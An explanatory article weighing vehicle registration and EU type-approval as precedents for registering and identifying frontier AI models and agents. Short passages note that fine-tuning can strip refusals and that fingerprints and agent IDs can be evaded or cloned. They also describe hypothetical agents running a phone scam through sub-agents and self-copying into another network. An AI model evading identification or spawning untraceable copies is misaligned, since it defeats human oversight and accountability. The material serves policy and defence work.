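# Vehicle registration and type-approval as precedents for registering and certifying frontier AI models

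## What vehicle registration and approval do, and the question for AI

Vehicle registration is the official record of a road vehicle and the person responsible for it. Type-approval is a public authority's certification, before sale, that a vehicle design meets the required standards. Governments have registered motor vehicles for more than a century, and most now also regulate vehicle design, drivers and maintenance. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed comparable measures for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These include official registers of models, licences for developers and tests before release. Cars are an obvious place to look for a precedent because a fairly small number of companies make them, much of the public uses them, and they can kill bystanders as well as the people who chose to ride in them.

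### Four controls on road vehicles

Cars and their drivers are subject to four controls, although people often say simply that cars are "licensed". European Union law sets out each control in a separate act, which makes them easier to tell apart than in most countries.

Approval applies to a vehicle's design. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority, the government body that grants, refuses or withdraws type-approvals, certifies that a type of vehicle meets the administrative and technical requirements. A type is a group of vehicles that share a prescribed set of features, and it may include variants and versions. One certificate covers every car of that type. The manufacturer must obtain approval before it sells any of them. The law defines the manufacturer as the company responsible for approval and production, even if other firms did much of the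 design and construction. The manufacturer then issues certificates of conformity for the cars it builds, certifying that each matches the approved type. If cars already on the road turn out not to conform, it must immediately correct them, withdraw them from the market or recall them.

Registration concerns the individual vehicle. The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/37/EC* (1999) defines it as the administrative authorisation for a vehicle to enter into service in road traffic, which involves identifying the vehicle and issuing it a number. The certificate lists the holder's name and address, the vehicle's make and type, its vehicle identification number (VIN, a 17-character code that identifies one vehicle for life) and, where available, its type-approval number. The record links one vehicle to a design and to a person. Authorities can suspend a registered vehicle's permission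 to use the road, and they permanently cancel its registration when it is scrapped.

That person need not own the car. In Britain, where the usual term is registered keeper, Safe Driving for Life's *The V5C*, a guide to the registration document, warns buyers that the keeper is responsible for taxing the vehicle and does not necessarily have a legal claim to it. Keepers who sell to a motor trader remain legally responsible until the trader has reported the sale and the keeper's details are off the record, according to the DVLA (2021), Britain's vehicle licensing agency. Registration ensures that somebody is always responsible for the car and that the authorities have an address for that person, though it does not by itself make the car safer.

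A driving licence is issued to a person. The latest EU driving-licence directive (European Union, 2025) requires applicants for a car licence to pass a theory test and a test of skills and behaviour, and to meet minimum standards of physical and mental fitness. A car licence normally lasts 15 years and a lorry or bus licence five. Drivers must still be fit to drive when they renew, although a member state may accept a self-assessment form from car drivers instead of a medical examination. The licence covers a category of vehicles, not a particular car, so the vehicle register does not show who is driving.

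Periodic inspection checks the condition of each vehicle. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/45/EU* (2014), cars and vans must undergo a roadworthiness test four years after first registration and every two years after that. Taxis, ambulances, buses and heavy lorries must undergo one every year, starting one year after first registration. Authorities may require an earlier test, for instance after an accident that damaged the steering or brakes, after a modification to the vehicle's safety systems, or when the registration holder changes. Inspectors at authorised centres, public or private, examine the vehicle without dismantling it and classify defects as minor, major or dangerous. A vehicle with a major defect fails and must be retested within two months. If a defect is dangerous, the authority can bar the vehicle from public roads until the defect is repaired. The directive lets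 each country define in its own law who must keep a vehicle roadworthy.

The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026), an announcement of 2 December, reports a provisional agreement with the European Parliament on new rules for vehicle inspection and registration. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026), the agreement keeps the two-year inspection interval and adds checks of driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. Inspections that developed around brakes, lamps and tyres would then also cover functions that depend on software. Both institutions must still formally adopt the agreement, after which member states will have three years to write it into national law.

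The four controls depend on one another. Member states may register only vehicles that comply with the approval rules, and *Type approval for vehicles*, a summary by the German car industry's association, VDA, states that without type-approval there is no registration in the European market. Test centres send inspection results to the registration authority, which records any suspension. But each control deals with a different failure. Suppose a car does not brake in time and hits a cyclist. If every car of the type has the same braking flaw, the manufacturer must fix it in all of them. If this car's brake pads had worn through, the fault lies in upkeep, and an inspection might have caught it. If the driver's eyesight was too poor to see the cyclist, licensing is the relevant control. And if the driver left the scene, the police can use the number plate to find the keeper, who may or may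 not have been driving.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are close to random when training starts. During training, the developer's computers run an enormous quantity of text and other data through the model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed proposal for regulating such models, pointed out that this fairly simple procedure produces surprisingly broad abilities, and that dangerous ones can arise unexpectedly. Engineers specify a car's braking distance and then build to it, whereas a developer finds out much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

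A trained model's weights are computer files. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware or alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a legal assistant, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, generally for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

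Deployment means making the model available for use, within a company or to the public, directly or inside another product. A developer can offer the model through a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). In both cases the weights normally stay on servers that the developer or its hosting company controls, and those servers run many identical copies at once, starting and stopping them as demand changes. The developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot reliably get them back afterward.

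"Frontier" models are harder to define than cars. Anderljung and colleagues defined them as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition includes models not yet known to be dangerous, which matters because many of the precautions they proposed have to come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested looking first at models trained with a very large amount of computation.

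Legislators have since done much the same. A training-compute threshold counts the elementary arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need roughly 317 years to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand such chips would reach it in about 12 days and the Californian threshold in about 116. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

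A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the European threshold. A model with 500 billion weights would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach the Californian threshold.

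The European Union's vehicle approval rules also use numerical thresholds, defining a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 km/h. But speed directly affects how much harm a crash does, while computation is only a proxy for a model's ability. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and algorithms can also make a model one of the most capable. A fixed computation threshold will therefore probably miss later models that are as capable as those it once covered.

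### Candidate counterparts

Anyone who proposes borrowing from vehicle law has to specify what in AI corresponds to the car, the keeper and the other elements of that law. The table lists the most natural candidates.

| Vehicle system | Candidate in AI | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Developer | Little, except where another firm fine-tunes the model |
| Type of vehicle | Model version | Yes: no agreed list of features marks off one version from the next |
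| Individual vehicle | A deployment, or a single running copy | Yes, more than any other row |
| Registered keeper | Deployer, the firm that makes the model available | Yes: often the developer itself, and sometimes unknown |
| Driver | User | Yes: the user may not control what the model does step by step |

For the first row, vehicle law already has a rule covering vehicles that pass through several companies, as when one builds a chassis and another adds the body. Under the European Union's approval regulation, a manufacturer that modifies parts already approved at an earlier stage becomes responsible for the approval and conformity of what it modified. A similar rule for AI would make a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model responsible for its changes. Those changes would be hard to isolate, however. Fitting a new lorry body doesn't alter the headlamps, but fine-tuning adjusts numbers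 on which all of the model's behaviour depends, so the original developer's test results may no longer hold for any of it.

The comparison is weakest at the level of the individual vehicle. A car is a single object that exists in one place at a time for perhaps fifteen years, whereas a running copy of a model may last only minutes and is identical to thousands of others. A register of such copies would be out of date almost immediately. A deployment (this model version, offered by this company through this service) is a more workable unit to register because it lasts longer and has a company responsible for it. However, registering deployments would not cover weights that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

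The keeper row has the same gap. When a developer runs its own chatbot, a separate entry for the deployer adds little. When a bank or a hospital builds the model into its own service, the British distinction between keeper and owner becomes useful, because that organisation can be answerable for the deployment without owning the model. Chatbot users, unlike drivers, don't take a test first. A driver also steers continuously, while a user may type one instruction and leave the model to carry out a long series of actions. The model is then arguably more like a driver than the user is.

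The table has no row for periodic inspection because its main purpose is to catch wear, and model weights do not wear out. But there is another reason to repeat tests. Anderljung and colleagues observed that the assessed risk of a deployed model can change as new information arrives and as people find ways to enhance the model after release. They wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment when that happens.

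### The two questions and the main positions

Two questions for AI are whether governments can adapt all or part of the vehicle system to frontier models and their deployments, and what the size of the vehicle fleet implies about how much oversight AI would need. The number of vehicles alone doesn't answer the second question. According to VDA, European type-approval affects around 13 million cars and two million commercial vehicles a year, but an approval authority examines designs, and there are far fewer of those. Whether the scale of AI oversight would be closer to the number of vehicles or the number of designs depends largely on what counts as the AI equivalent of an individual vehicle.

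Opinion on the first question divides roughly four ways. Some want a public authority to examine and approve a frontier model before anyone may deploy it. Anderljung and colleagues considered a version of this, with licences for deployment and potentially for development. Others would require only registration, so that governments know which models exist and who is responsible for them, and would leave release decisions to developers. A third group favours self-certification with recall, the American system for cars, in which developers would declare their own compliance and a regulator would check and order remedies afterwards. A fourth group thinks the comparison misleads, because car regulators have settled tests for known hazards and can trace a faulty car to its keeper, while tests for dangerous AI capabilities are still immature and nobody can recall model weights that thousands of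 people have copied.

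## How a vehicle is identified, and what could identify an AI model

### Why registration began

In August 1893 the Paris police issued an ordinance requiring every motor vehicle to carry a metal plate with its owner's name and address and a distinctive number. France has had number plates nationwide since 1901. Britain followed with the Motor Car Act 1903, under which local councils registered cars and gave each a number to display. The Act also required owners to help identify a driver who had committed an offence and refused to give a name.

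A motorist could injure someone and be several streets away before anybody asked for a name. Bystanders had no time to read an address off a moving car, but they could remember a short number, and the council's list linked that number to the car's owner. The plate made it harder to leave a collision without being traced, although the police still had to ask the owner who had been driving.

### The identifiers on a modern car

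Cars now have several identifiers, which different organisations assign for different purposes.

| Identifier | What it points to | Who issues it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plate | One vehicle, through the register | Registration authority | In Britain a keeper can move a number to another car; in France, since 2009, it stays with the vehicle |
| VIN | One vehicle | Manufacturer | Never |
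| Type-approval number | A design | Approval authority | When the authority approves a change to the design |
| Certificate of conformity | One VIN and the approved type it belongs to | Manufacturer | Never |
| Keeper record | A person or firm | Registration authority, from what keepers report | At each change of keeper or address |

Each record can be used to find another. If a witness to a hit-and-run notes the plate, the police can look up the car's make, colour, VIN and keeper in the register, and the keeper has to tell them who was driving. If they suspect that the brakes failed, they can use the VIN to find the certificate of conformity, which gives the type-approval number covering every car of that design. In the other direction, a manufacturer with a list of faulty VINs can find the keepers' addresses through the register.

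American manufacturers began using VINs in 1954, with no standard format. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, required a standard 17 characters. The letters I, O and Q are excluded because they look like 1 and 0. In the hypothetical VIN 1M8GDM9AXKP042788, the first three characters identify the manufacturer, and the initial 1 indicates the United States. The next five, GDM9A, describe features of the vehicle, such as its model, body or engine, in the manufacturer's own code. The ninth character, X, is a check digit. K is the model year, which could be 1989 or 2019 because the code repeats every 30 years; in a car, a numeral in position seven indicates the earlier date. P is the assembly plant and 042788 is the serial number. Roughly, the first half of a VIN describes the kind of vehicle and the second half identifies the individual vehicle.

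### What the check digit catches

A check digit is a character calculated from all the others so that a computer can detect copying errors. Under the North American rule, the computer first converts each letter to a number using a fixed list (A is 1, M is 4, P is 7). It then multiplies each value by a weight for its position, adds the products and divides the total by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for 10. The weights, listed in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), give the following for the example.

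| Position | Character | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | M | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | G | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | D | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | M | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | X (check digit) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | K | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 11 | P | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
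| 15 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The products add up to 351. Since 351 = 31 × 11 + 10, the remainder is 10 and the check digit is X.

Suppose a clerk misreads the 4 in the serial number as a 9. That position has a weight of 6, so the total rises by 5 × 6 = 30, to 381. The remainder is now 7, which does not match the X, and the computer rejects the entry. The check catches any single wrong character whose value differs from that of the right one. Such an error changes the total by the position's weight (at most 10) times the difference in values (at most 9), and because 11 is prime, that product is never a multiple of 11. The check misses a few substitutions between characters with the same value, such as B for K, which both count as 2. But the pairs that people most easily confuse (S and 5, B and 8, Z and 2) all have different values. The check also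 catches nearly all swaps of neighbouring characters. A VIN garbled at random has a 1 in 11 chance of passing.

The check digit does not protect against fraud. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), its purpose is to verify that a VIN was transcribed accurately. Anyone can invent a VIN and calculate the right digit for it, and a thief who stamps a legitimate car's VIN on a stolen one copies a valid check digit too. Somebody has to compare records or inspect the cars to discover that two of them share a VIN. European rules do not require a check digit.

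### How vehicle registers fail

Britain measures one kind of failure, untaxed vehicles, fairly well. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023), 1.3% of vehicles in UK traffic that year were unlicensed, meaning untaxed, as were an estimated 498,000, or 1.2%, of all vehicles in active use. The department based these figures on registration marks observed at 269 roadside sites in June and early July. They are still the latest available because the department has postponed the next release, according to its *Vehicles statistics*.

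The share of vehicles that were unlicensed rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2015. The Department for Transport thought that changes to the licensing system in October 2014 probably explained most of the rise. Britain abolished the paper tax disc that drivers displayed in the windscreen and, according to TaxiPoint's *More than 600,000 unlicensed vehicles on UK roads costs Treasury £94million*, any remaining tax stopped passing to a vehicle's new owner. A buyer who assumed that the car was still taxed could now break the law by driving it home. The cars and drivers were much the same as before, so most of the increase probably came from changing what people had to do when a car was sold.

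Some evaders are more stubborn. A quarter of those in the 2023 survey had not paid vehicle tax for more than six months, according to IAM RoadSmart, a road-safety charity. The authorities clamped more than 150,000 untaxed vehicles in 2025, and 28,000 drivers illegally removed the clamps, according to GB News' *Car tax issues prompt 28,000 drivers to illegally remove wheel clamps*.

An untaxed car may still be traceable, however. Most probably have a keeper on record, which is how the authorities know where to send the penalty. Cars with cloned plates are harder to trace. A criminal copies the number of a car of the same make and colour, and cameras then attribute everything the clone does to an innocent keeper. The roadside survey would also miss clones of taxed cars, because it would count them as taxed. Keeper records also go out of date when people move house or sell a car without reporting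 it, and some vehicles have never been registered. The 1.3% therefore measures how many people fail to tax their vehicles, and it shouldn't be read as the share of cars that the police could not trace.

Even so, a vehicle register has the great advantage that most errors in it have a fair chance of being discovered eventually. A car isn't much use unless it is driven on public roads, where a camera or a police officer can compare the plate with the vehicle and the vehicle with the record.

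### Hashes, fingerprints and version names

For AI, the nearest thing to a VIN is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file in such a way that nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same code. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces that to 64 characters. If a billion different models had SHA-256 hashes, the probability that any two would match by accident would be about 4 in 10⁶⁰. A hash is better than a VIN in one respect. It does not have to be stamped on the model, and a thief cannot replace it with another model's hash, because anyone with the file can recalculate it.

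The hash of a model's weight file changes completely if even one weight changes in its last decimal place. Fine-tuning produces a new hash, and so does quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) or saving the weights in another file format, even though the model may behave almost exactly as before. A car, by contrast, keeps its VIN through a respray and a new engine. With a register of hashes, an official could confirm that a file is exactly the one the developer registered. If the hashes did not match, the official could not tell from them whether the file was a trivial conversion or a model retrained to help with cyberattacks.

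Customers of a hosted model never see the weights, so they cannot calculate the hash and have to trust the provider about which file is running. A hash would work very well for an inspector with access to the servers who only needed to check whether the file in use is the one that testers examined.

Model fingerprints are meant to survive alteration. A developer can train a model to answer a few secret prompts with an odd phrase, then put those prompts to a suspect model. Investigators can also compare the two models' weights, or their answers to many ordinary prompts, and estimate how closely they are related. This is more like recovering a filed-off chassis number than reading a VIN. The result is a degree of resemblance, so somebody has to set a threshold for a match, and a lenient one will produce false matches. People who discover the secret prompts can train the answers away. Someone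 can also train a new model on the original's outputs, which transfers much of its ability without any of its weights. A match shows where a model came from, which is useful in a dispute over theft, but it doesn't show who is running the copy.

A version name is the easiest identifier to use but also the easiest to get wrong, and on its own it is about as reliable as the badge on a car's boot lid. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) pointed out that one product, such as ChatGPT, can run on several models. They also found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the developer's published description of the model. A request sent over the internet can include the name of the AI system that sent it, but an attacker can enter any name.

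They suggested an identifier in two parts, one shared by every copy of a system and one unique to a particular copy in use. A VIN has a similar structure, with characters for the type followed by a serial number. The shared part would change whenever the model behind a product changed. A fine-tuned version would get its own identifier with a link to the original's. A hash doesn't provide this link, but the link depends on whoever did the fine-tuning to record it.

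Providers' customer accounts are already something like keeper records. An account often has a name and a payment card attached, and the provider can suspend it. But as Chan and colleagues observed, accounts only separate one user's activity from another's, and the tokens that let software use an online service generally identify a user or a device only within that service. If someone runs fifty AI agents from one account, the account does not show which one misbehaved, and another company that agent dealt with may know the same customer by a different token. Internet addresses do not help much either, since they change and several people can share one.

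### Identifying a deployed agent

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions, such as booking a flight or making phone calls. Identification matters most for agents because, like cars, they can harm people who never chose to deal with them. Researchers and governments have also concentrated their identification efforts on agents.

Chan and colleagues wanted to give an ID to each "instance", which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would contain the identifier and any useful attributes, such as a system card, past incidents, and perhaps the IDs of other agents that the instance had created. In one of their scenarios, a user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, to call victims. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police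 follow the links from sub-agent to parent agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues conceded that tracing internet addresses might lead to the same person, only more slowly, so in this case the IDs may mostly save police time.

They were also more careful about forgery than the designers of the VIN. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a respectable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is like cloning a number plate, and they proposed preventing it by binding the ID cryptographically to each output. If that works, agents would be better protected than cars, whose plates anyone can photograph and reproduce. If it fails, innocent users would face false accusations, as car keepers do when their plates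 are cloned. The users would have more trouble proving their innocence, because they would have no physical evidence comparable to a car that differs in colour from the clone.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explicitly drew the comparison with licence plates. It described "identity binding", in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action, as internet providers already do with customer details in criminal investigations. Licence plates work the same way, since strangers can see the number but only some people may look up the name. But an agent's record could reveal far more than a car's. The 2024 paper had warned that businesses could log an agent's ID wherever it appeared, as they do with tracking cookies, and infer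 its user's preferences.

Short-lived copies are a problem for any such scheme. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every sub-agent its own ID, with a verifiable link to its parent, so that agents can be told apart even when they are cloned or run only briefly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Similarly, a car keeps its VIN when it moves abroad, but its plate belongs to one country's register.

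Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that IDs of this kind are enough. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which system approved the connection, or even how many systems there were. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identity as well, because people will not be able to control everything their agents do, and a penalty deters an AI system only if it falls on the system that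 misbehaved.

They propose registering a legal entity instead of the agent. This "A-corp" would be owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems, and it could hold property and be sued. Every official act would need the A-corp's digital certificate, which would lead to the owners whatever mixture of copies produced the act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related proposal by Werbach, also modelled on corporate law, with three tiers of registration. The lowest gives the agent a unique identifier. The next records its function, responsible deployer and access to data, in return for some legal protection. The highest adds a bond to pay for any harm.

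Vehicle registration has only ever provided thin identity. The keeper record links a car to a person, and it has never had to deal with goals of the car's own. If the argument for thick identity is right, AI models need a kind of identification for which vehicle registration offers no precedent. That is less of a reason to reject the keeper record, which Arbel and colleagues would want in any case, because thin identification is the necessary first step whenever a human should be liable.

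Governments have started with that step. In June 2026 Estonia announced plans for "AI ID codes", which are meant to make clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Stan's *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026) explained that an agent usually logs in as its user, with access to everything. With its own code, an agent might have permission only to view data, or to make payments up to a set limit. Estonia's scheme would combine a number plate with something like the categories on a driving licence. Gizmodo noted that the announcement did not specify when the scheme would start, how it would be enforced or which agents would need a code.

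The United States is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for the US standards institute NIST, outlines a possible project. The project would examine ways to trace an agent's actions to the human who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). Engineers are still working on the question too. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes it as a recurring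 theme at a recent meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards.

The closest parallel to a VIN is the 29-digit identity code that China's new national system gives each humanoid robot (CGTN, 2026). The code can stay attached to a robot because a robot, like a car, is one object in one place.

### Copied weights

A criminal who clones a car's number plate still needs a second car to put it on, and somebody had to build that car. Copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing, and the copy comes with nothing equivalent to a number plate. A 200-gigabyte set of weights takes about 27 minutes to download at one gigabit a second and fits on a portable drive. The person who has it can fine-tune it, rename it and pass it on. The register's entry for the original would remain accurate but would contain nothing about the copies. This applies both to weights that a developer has published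 and to weights that somebody has stolen.

The objection is serious, and the main proposals for agent IDs do not answer it. Chan and colleagues designed their system for companies that run models on behalf of users, and left open how it would work for people who run their own. They suggested an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, so that these people could get IDs and keep access to services that require them. But Let's Encrypt verifies only that an applicant controls a web address, so an equivalent for AI could show that someone had requested an ID without showing which model was using it. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues warned that certifying developers and cloud companies could be ineffective if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

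The usual reply is that the largest activities are hard to hide. Ten thousand chips could reach California's training threshold in about 116 days, and at around 700 watts each they would draw seven megawatts before any cooling. A government can require the companies that sell the chips and connect the power to report such sites. A hosted service with millions of customers is even easier to find because its provider advertises it. A register could therefore be reasonably complete for new frontier models and for the services through which most people use them. Officials would still depend on the company to disclose what it was training, since they could not identify a model from its electricity use.

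The visibility of data centres does a good deal to reveal who creates frontier models and who serves them to the public, but little to reveal who has altered one, because a single copy can run on relatively little equipment. A very large model, with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That takes thirteen 80-gigabyte chips, which fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers that a small company can buy or rent. If the company rents them, the cloud provider has its name and payment details but may not know what it is running. Smaller models need even less equipment, and fine-tuning is cheap.

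Banks and telephone companies could also check for a valid ID when an agent tries to do something, and refuse to deal with any agent that lacks one, whoever runs it. Officials would then not need a list of every copy, just as a car park guard can turn away a car without plates without knowing who built it. The difficulty is telling that a visitor is an agent. Some agents now sign their traffic, but *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns public services and businesses that others work through the customer's own browser or phone and may be indistinguishable from the customer. Limits on the action itself work even on unidentified agents, so Loosemore also recommends measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible, and a way to undo the result.

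They don't reach a copy that never contacts a service. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine, to write malware or plan an attack, need not appear in any register or pass any checkpoint until the harm is under way. Legislators have had little reason to prepare for this problem with vehicles, because a car can't hit anyone on the road while it is locked in a garage.

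## European type-approval, step by step

A VIN or a hash identifies a car or a file, but it does not show whether anyone has examined the design. In the European Union, type-approval provides that examination for cars, under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. Legislators tightened the rules because of software that deceived emissions tests, as the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* explains. According to the European Parliament, the changes strengthened testing before sale, checks on vehicles already on the market, and oversight of the approval process.

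The Alder is a hypothetical small car. Its manufacturer plans to sell it as a hatchback and an estate, each with either a three-cylinder petrol engine or an electric motor. The petrol engine will come in two power outputs.

### From application to approval

The manufacturer first compiles an information folder. It describes the car on an official template and includes data, drawings and photographs, in enough detail for officials to identify the type and run the procedure. Under the EU regulation, officials and testers can also access whatever they consider necessary of the car's software and algorithms, and can ask how the manufacturer developed them.

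Next, the manufacturer applies to an approval authority in any one member state. It must declare that no authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type, and that it has not abandoned an application elsewhere. If one country refuses, the manufacturer cannot try another. It cannot rename the car and start again either, because an authority must reject a car presented as a new type if the changes are too small to make it one.

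A manufacturer can still go first to the authority it expects to be easiest, and authorities collect fees from applicants, which gives them some reason to be accommodating. As a check, the European Commission normally assesses each authority every five years, reviews a random sample of its approvals, and publishes a summary.

Technical services carry out the tests in their own laboratories or supervise them at the manufacturer's facilities. A technical service may not design, make, supply or maintain the vehicles it assesses. As an exception, a carmaker's own accredited laboratory can act as the technical service for certain listed rules if it takes no part in design or production. A technical service's designation lasts at most five years, and the authority or an accreditation body monitors the service during that time.

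The manufacturer has to supply enough cars representing the type to check the available combinations of engine, gearbox, body style, number of doors and seats, side of the steering wheel and level of equipment. Where a test procedure allows a range of values, the technical service may choose any value within it, so the manufacturer can't tune the car to a single known test point. For some requirements, the authority may agree to computer simulation instead of a physical test.

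The requirements cover more than a hundred subjects, from child-seat anchorages to protection against cyberattacks, although some do not apply to cars. Manufacturers can have the whole car approved in a single operation or build up the approval in steps from separate certificates. Some certificates cover a system, such as the brakes. Others cover a component, such as a headlamp, which an authority can approve without reference to any particular car, or a "separate technical unit", a part that an authority can approve separately but only for use in specified types of vehicle. If the Alder uses a headlamp that a supplier has already had approved, the only remaining check on the headlamp is whether the manufacturer has fitted it correctly.

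Before granting the whole-vehicle approval, the authority checks that the separate certificates are valid and cover the car, and inspects sample cars to see whether they match the documents. It also checks that the manufacturer has adequate arrangements to keep production in line with the approved design. It then issues a numbered certificate and shares a copy and the test reports with the other member states and the Commission.

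The authority must refuse to approve a type of car, even one that meets every written requirement, if it finds that the car would still be seriously dangerous or could do grave damage to people's health or the environment. It must send the other authorities a detailed file with its reasons and evidence. A similar power would be valuable for frontier models, because any list of tests written today will probably omit some dangerous capability that appears later. It would also be more contentious, because an AI regulator might have to rely on its own judgement quite often, whereas car regulators have refined their written requirements over decades and should seldom need to go beyond them.

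### From the factory to the road

Once the Alder has its type-approval certificate, the factory can start building cars for sale. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car, signed by an employee with authority to commit the company legally. Nobody may sell or register the car without a valid certificate of conformity. The registration authority relies on the manufacturer's statement, rather than its own tests, to establish that the car matches a design that another authority has approved, possibly in another country.

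These certificates were traditionally paper documents. From 5 July 2026 the regulation requires manufacturers to supply them as electronic data, and member states to make each one publicly accessible by VIN. A buyer should therefore be able to use a car's VIN to look up its approved characteristics.

Conformity of production checks continue for as long as the factory builds the Alder. The approval authority has samples from the manufacturer's premises checked or tested as often as the technical rules require, or at least once every three years if the rules don't say how often. Where a test allows a range of values, the testers must now choose a value at random. If production no longer matches the approved type, the authority must either make sure the manufacturer corrects it or withdraw the approval.

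The manufacturer must also report any change to the details in the approval file, and the authority decides how to treat it. If no test needs repeating, the authority issues a revision, which updates the file. If the change requires further tests or alters the certificate itself, the authority issues an extension. A change too large for an extension needs a new approval. A corrected drawing would probably need a revision, a more powerful engine an extension, and a new body structure a new approval.

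A car's approval has no fixed expiry date. Seven years after the last update to the file, the authority must verify that the type still meets all relevant rules, though it need not repeat the tests. The approval lapses before then if the car cannot meet new mandatory requirements, or if the manufacturer has built no cars of that type for two years. When new requirements end an approval, a member state may let the manufacturer register a limited number of unsold cars for another 12 months. Seven years between checks would be far too long for frontier models, which developers replace within months.

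### When something goes wrong

Suppose a Spanish authority approved the Alder, and Danish officials later find that its seat belts can come loose. Denmark must require the manufacturer to remove the risk without delay. If the manufacturer does not, Denmark can stop sales or order a recall on its own territory. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within a month, they must all take similar measures. If any of them objects, the Commission decides for the whole Union. Registered holders get the repair free, and the manufacturer must reimburse those who have already paid for one, up to the cost of the official remedy.

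Denmark might instead conclude that Spain should never have approved the car. It must then refuse to recognise the approval. Spain has a month to confirm the error or object. If it confirms the error, it must withdraw the approval, and if it objects, the Commission again decides. Withdrawing an approval does not by itself take existing cars off the road, so the authorities have to use the correction and recall procedure for those. An approval also becomes invalid if it turns out to rest on false declarations, falsified results or withheld data.

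The procedure lets one country act immediately on a danger that another country missed, without letting the first country close its market permanently on a pretext. It can be slow when governments disagree, because the regulation sets no fixed deadline for the Commission's decision. A month of disagreement could take up a large part of an AI model's commercial life.

### The 1958 Agreement

In the European Union, a member state may not block a car that has a valid approval, except through the safeguards just described. A 1958 United Nations treaty has a similar effect in a wider group of countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Once any party approves a system or part under a UN Regulation, the other parties that apply the same regulation recognise that approval, according to *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), a guide from OICA, the international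 carmakers' association.

Suppose the Alder contains 40 systems and parts that need approval, and the manufacturer sells it in 30 countries. The manufacturer and its suppliers would need 1,200 approvals if every country required its own, but only 40 with full mutual recognition. Suppliers save the most, since one approved headlamp can go into many cars.

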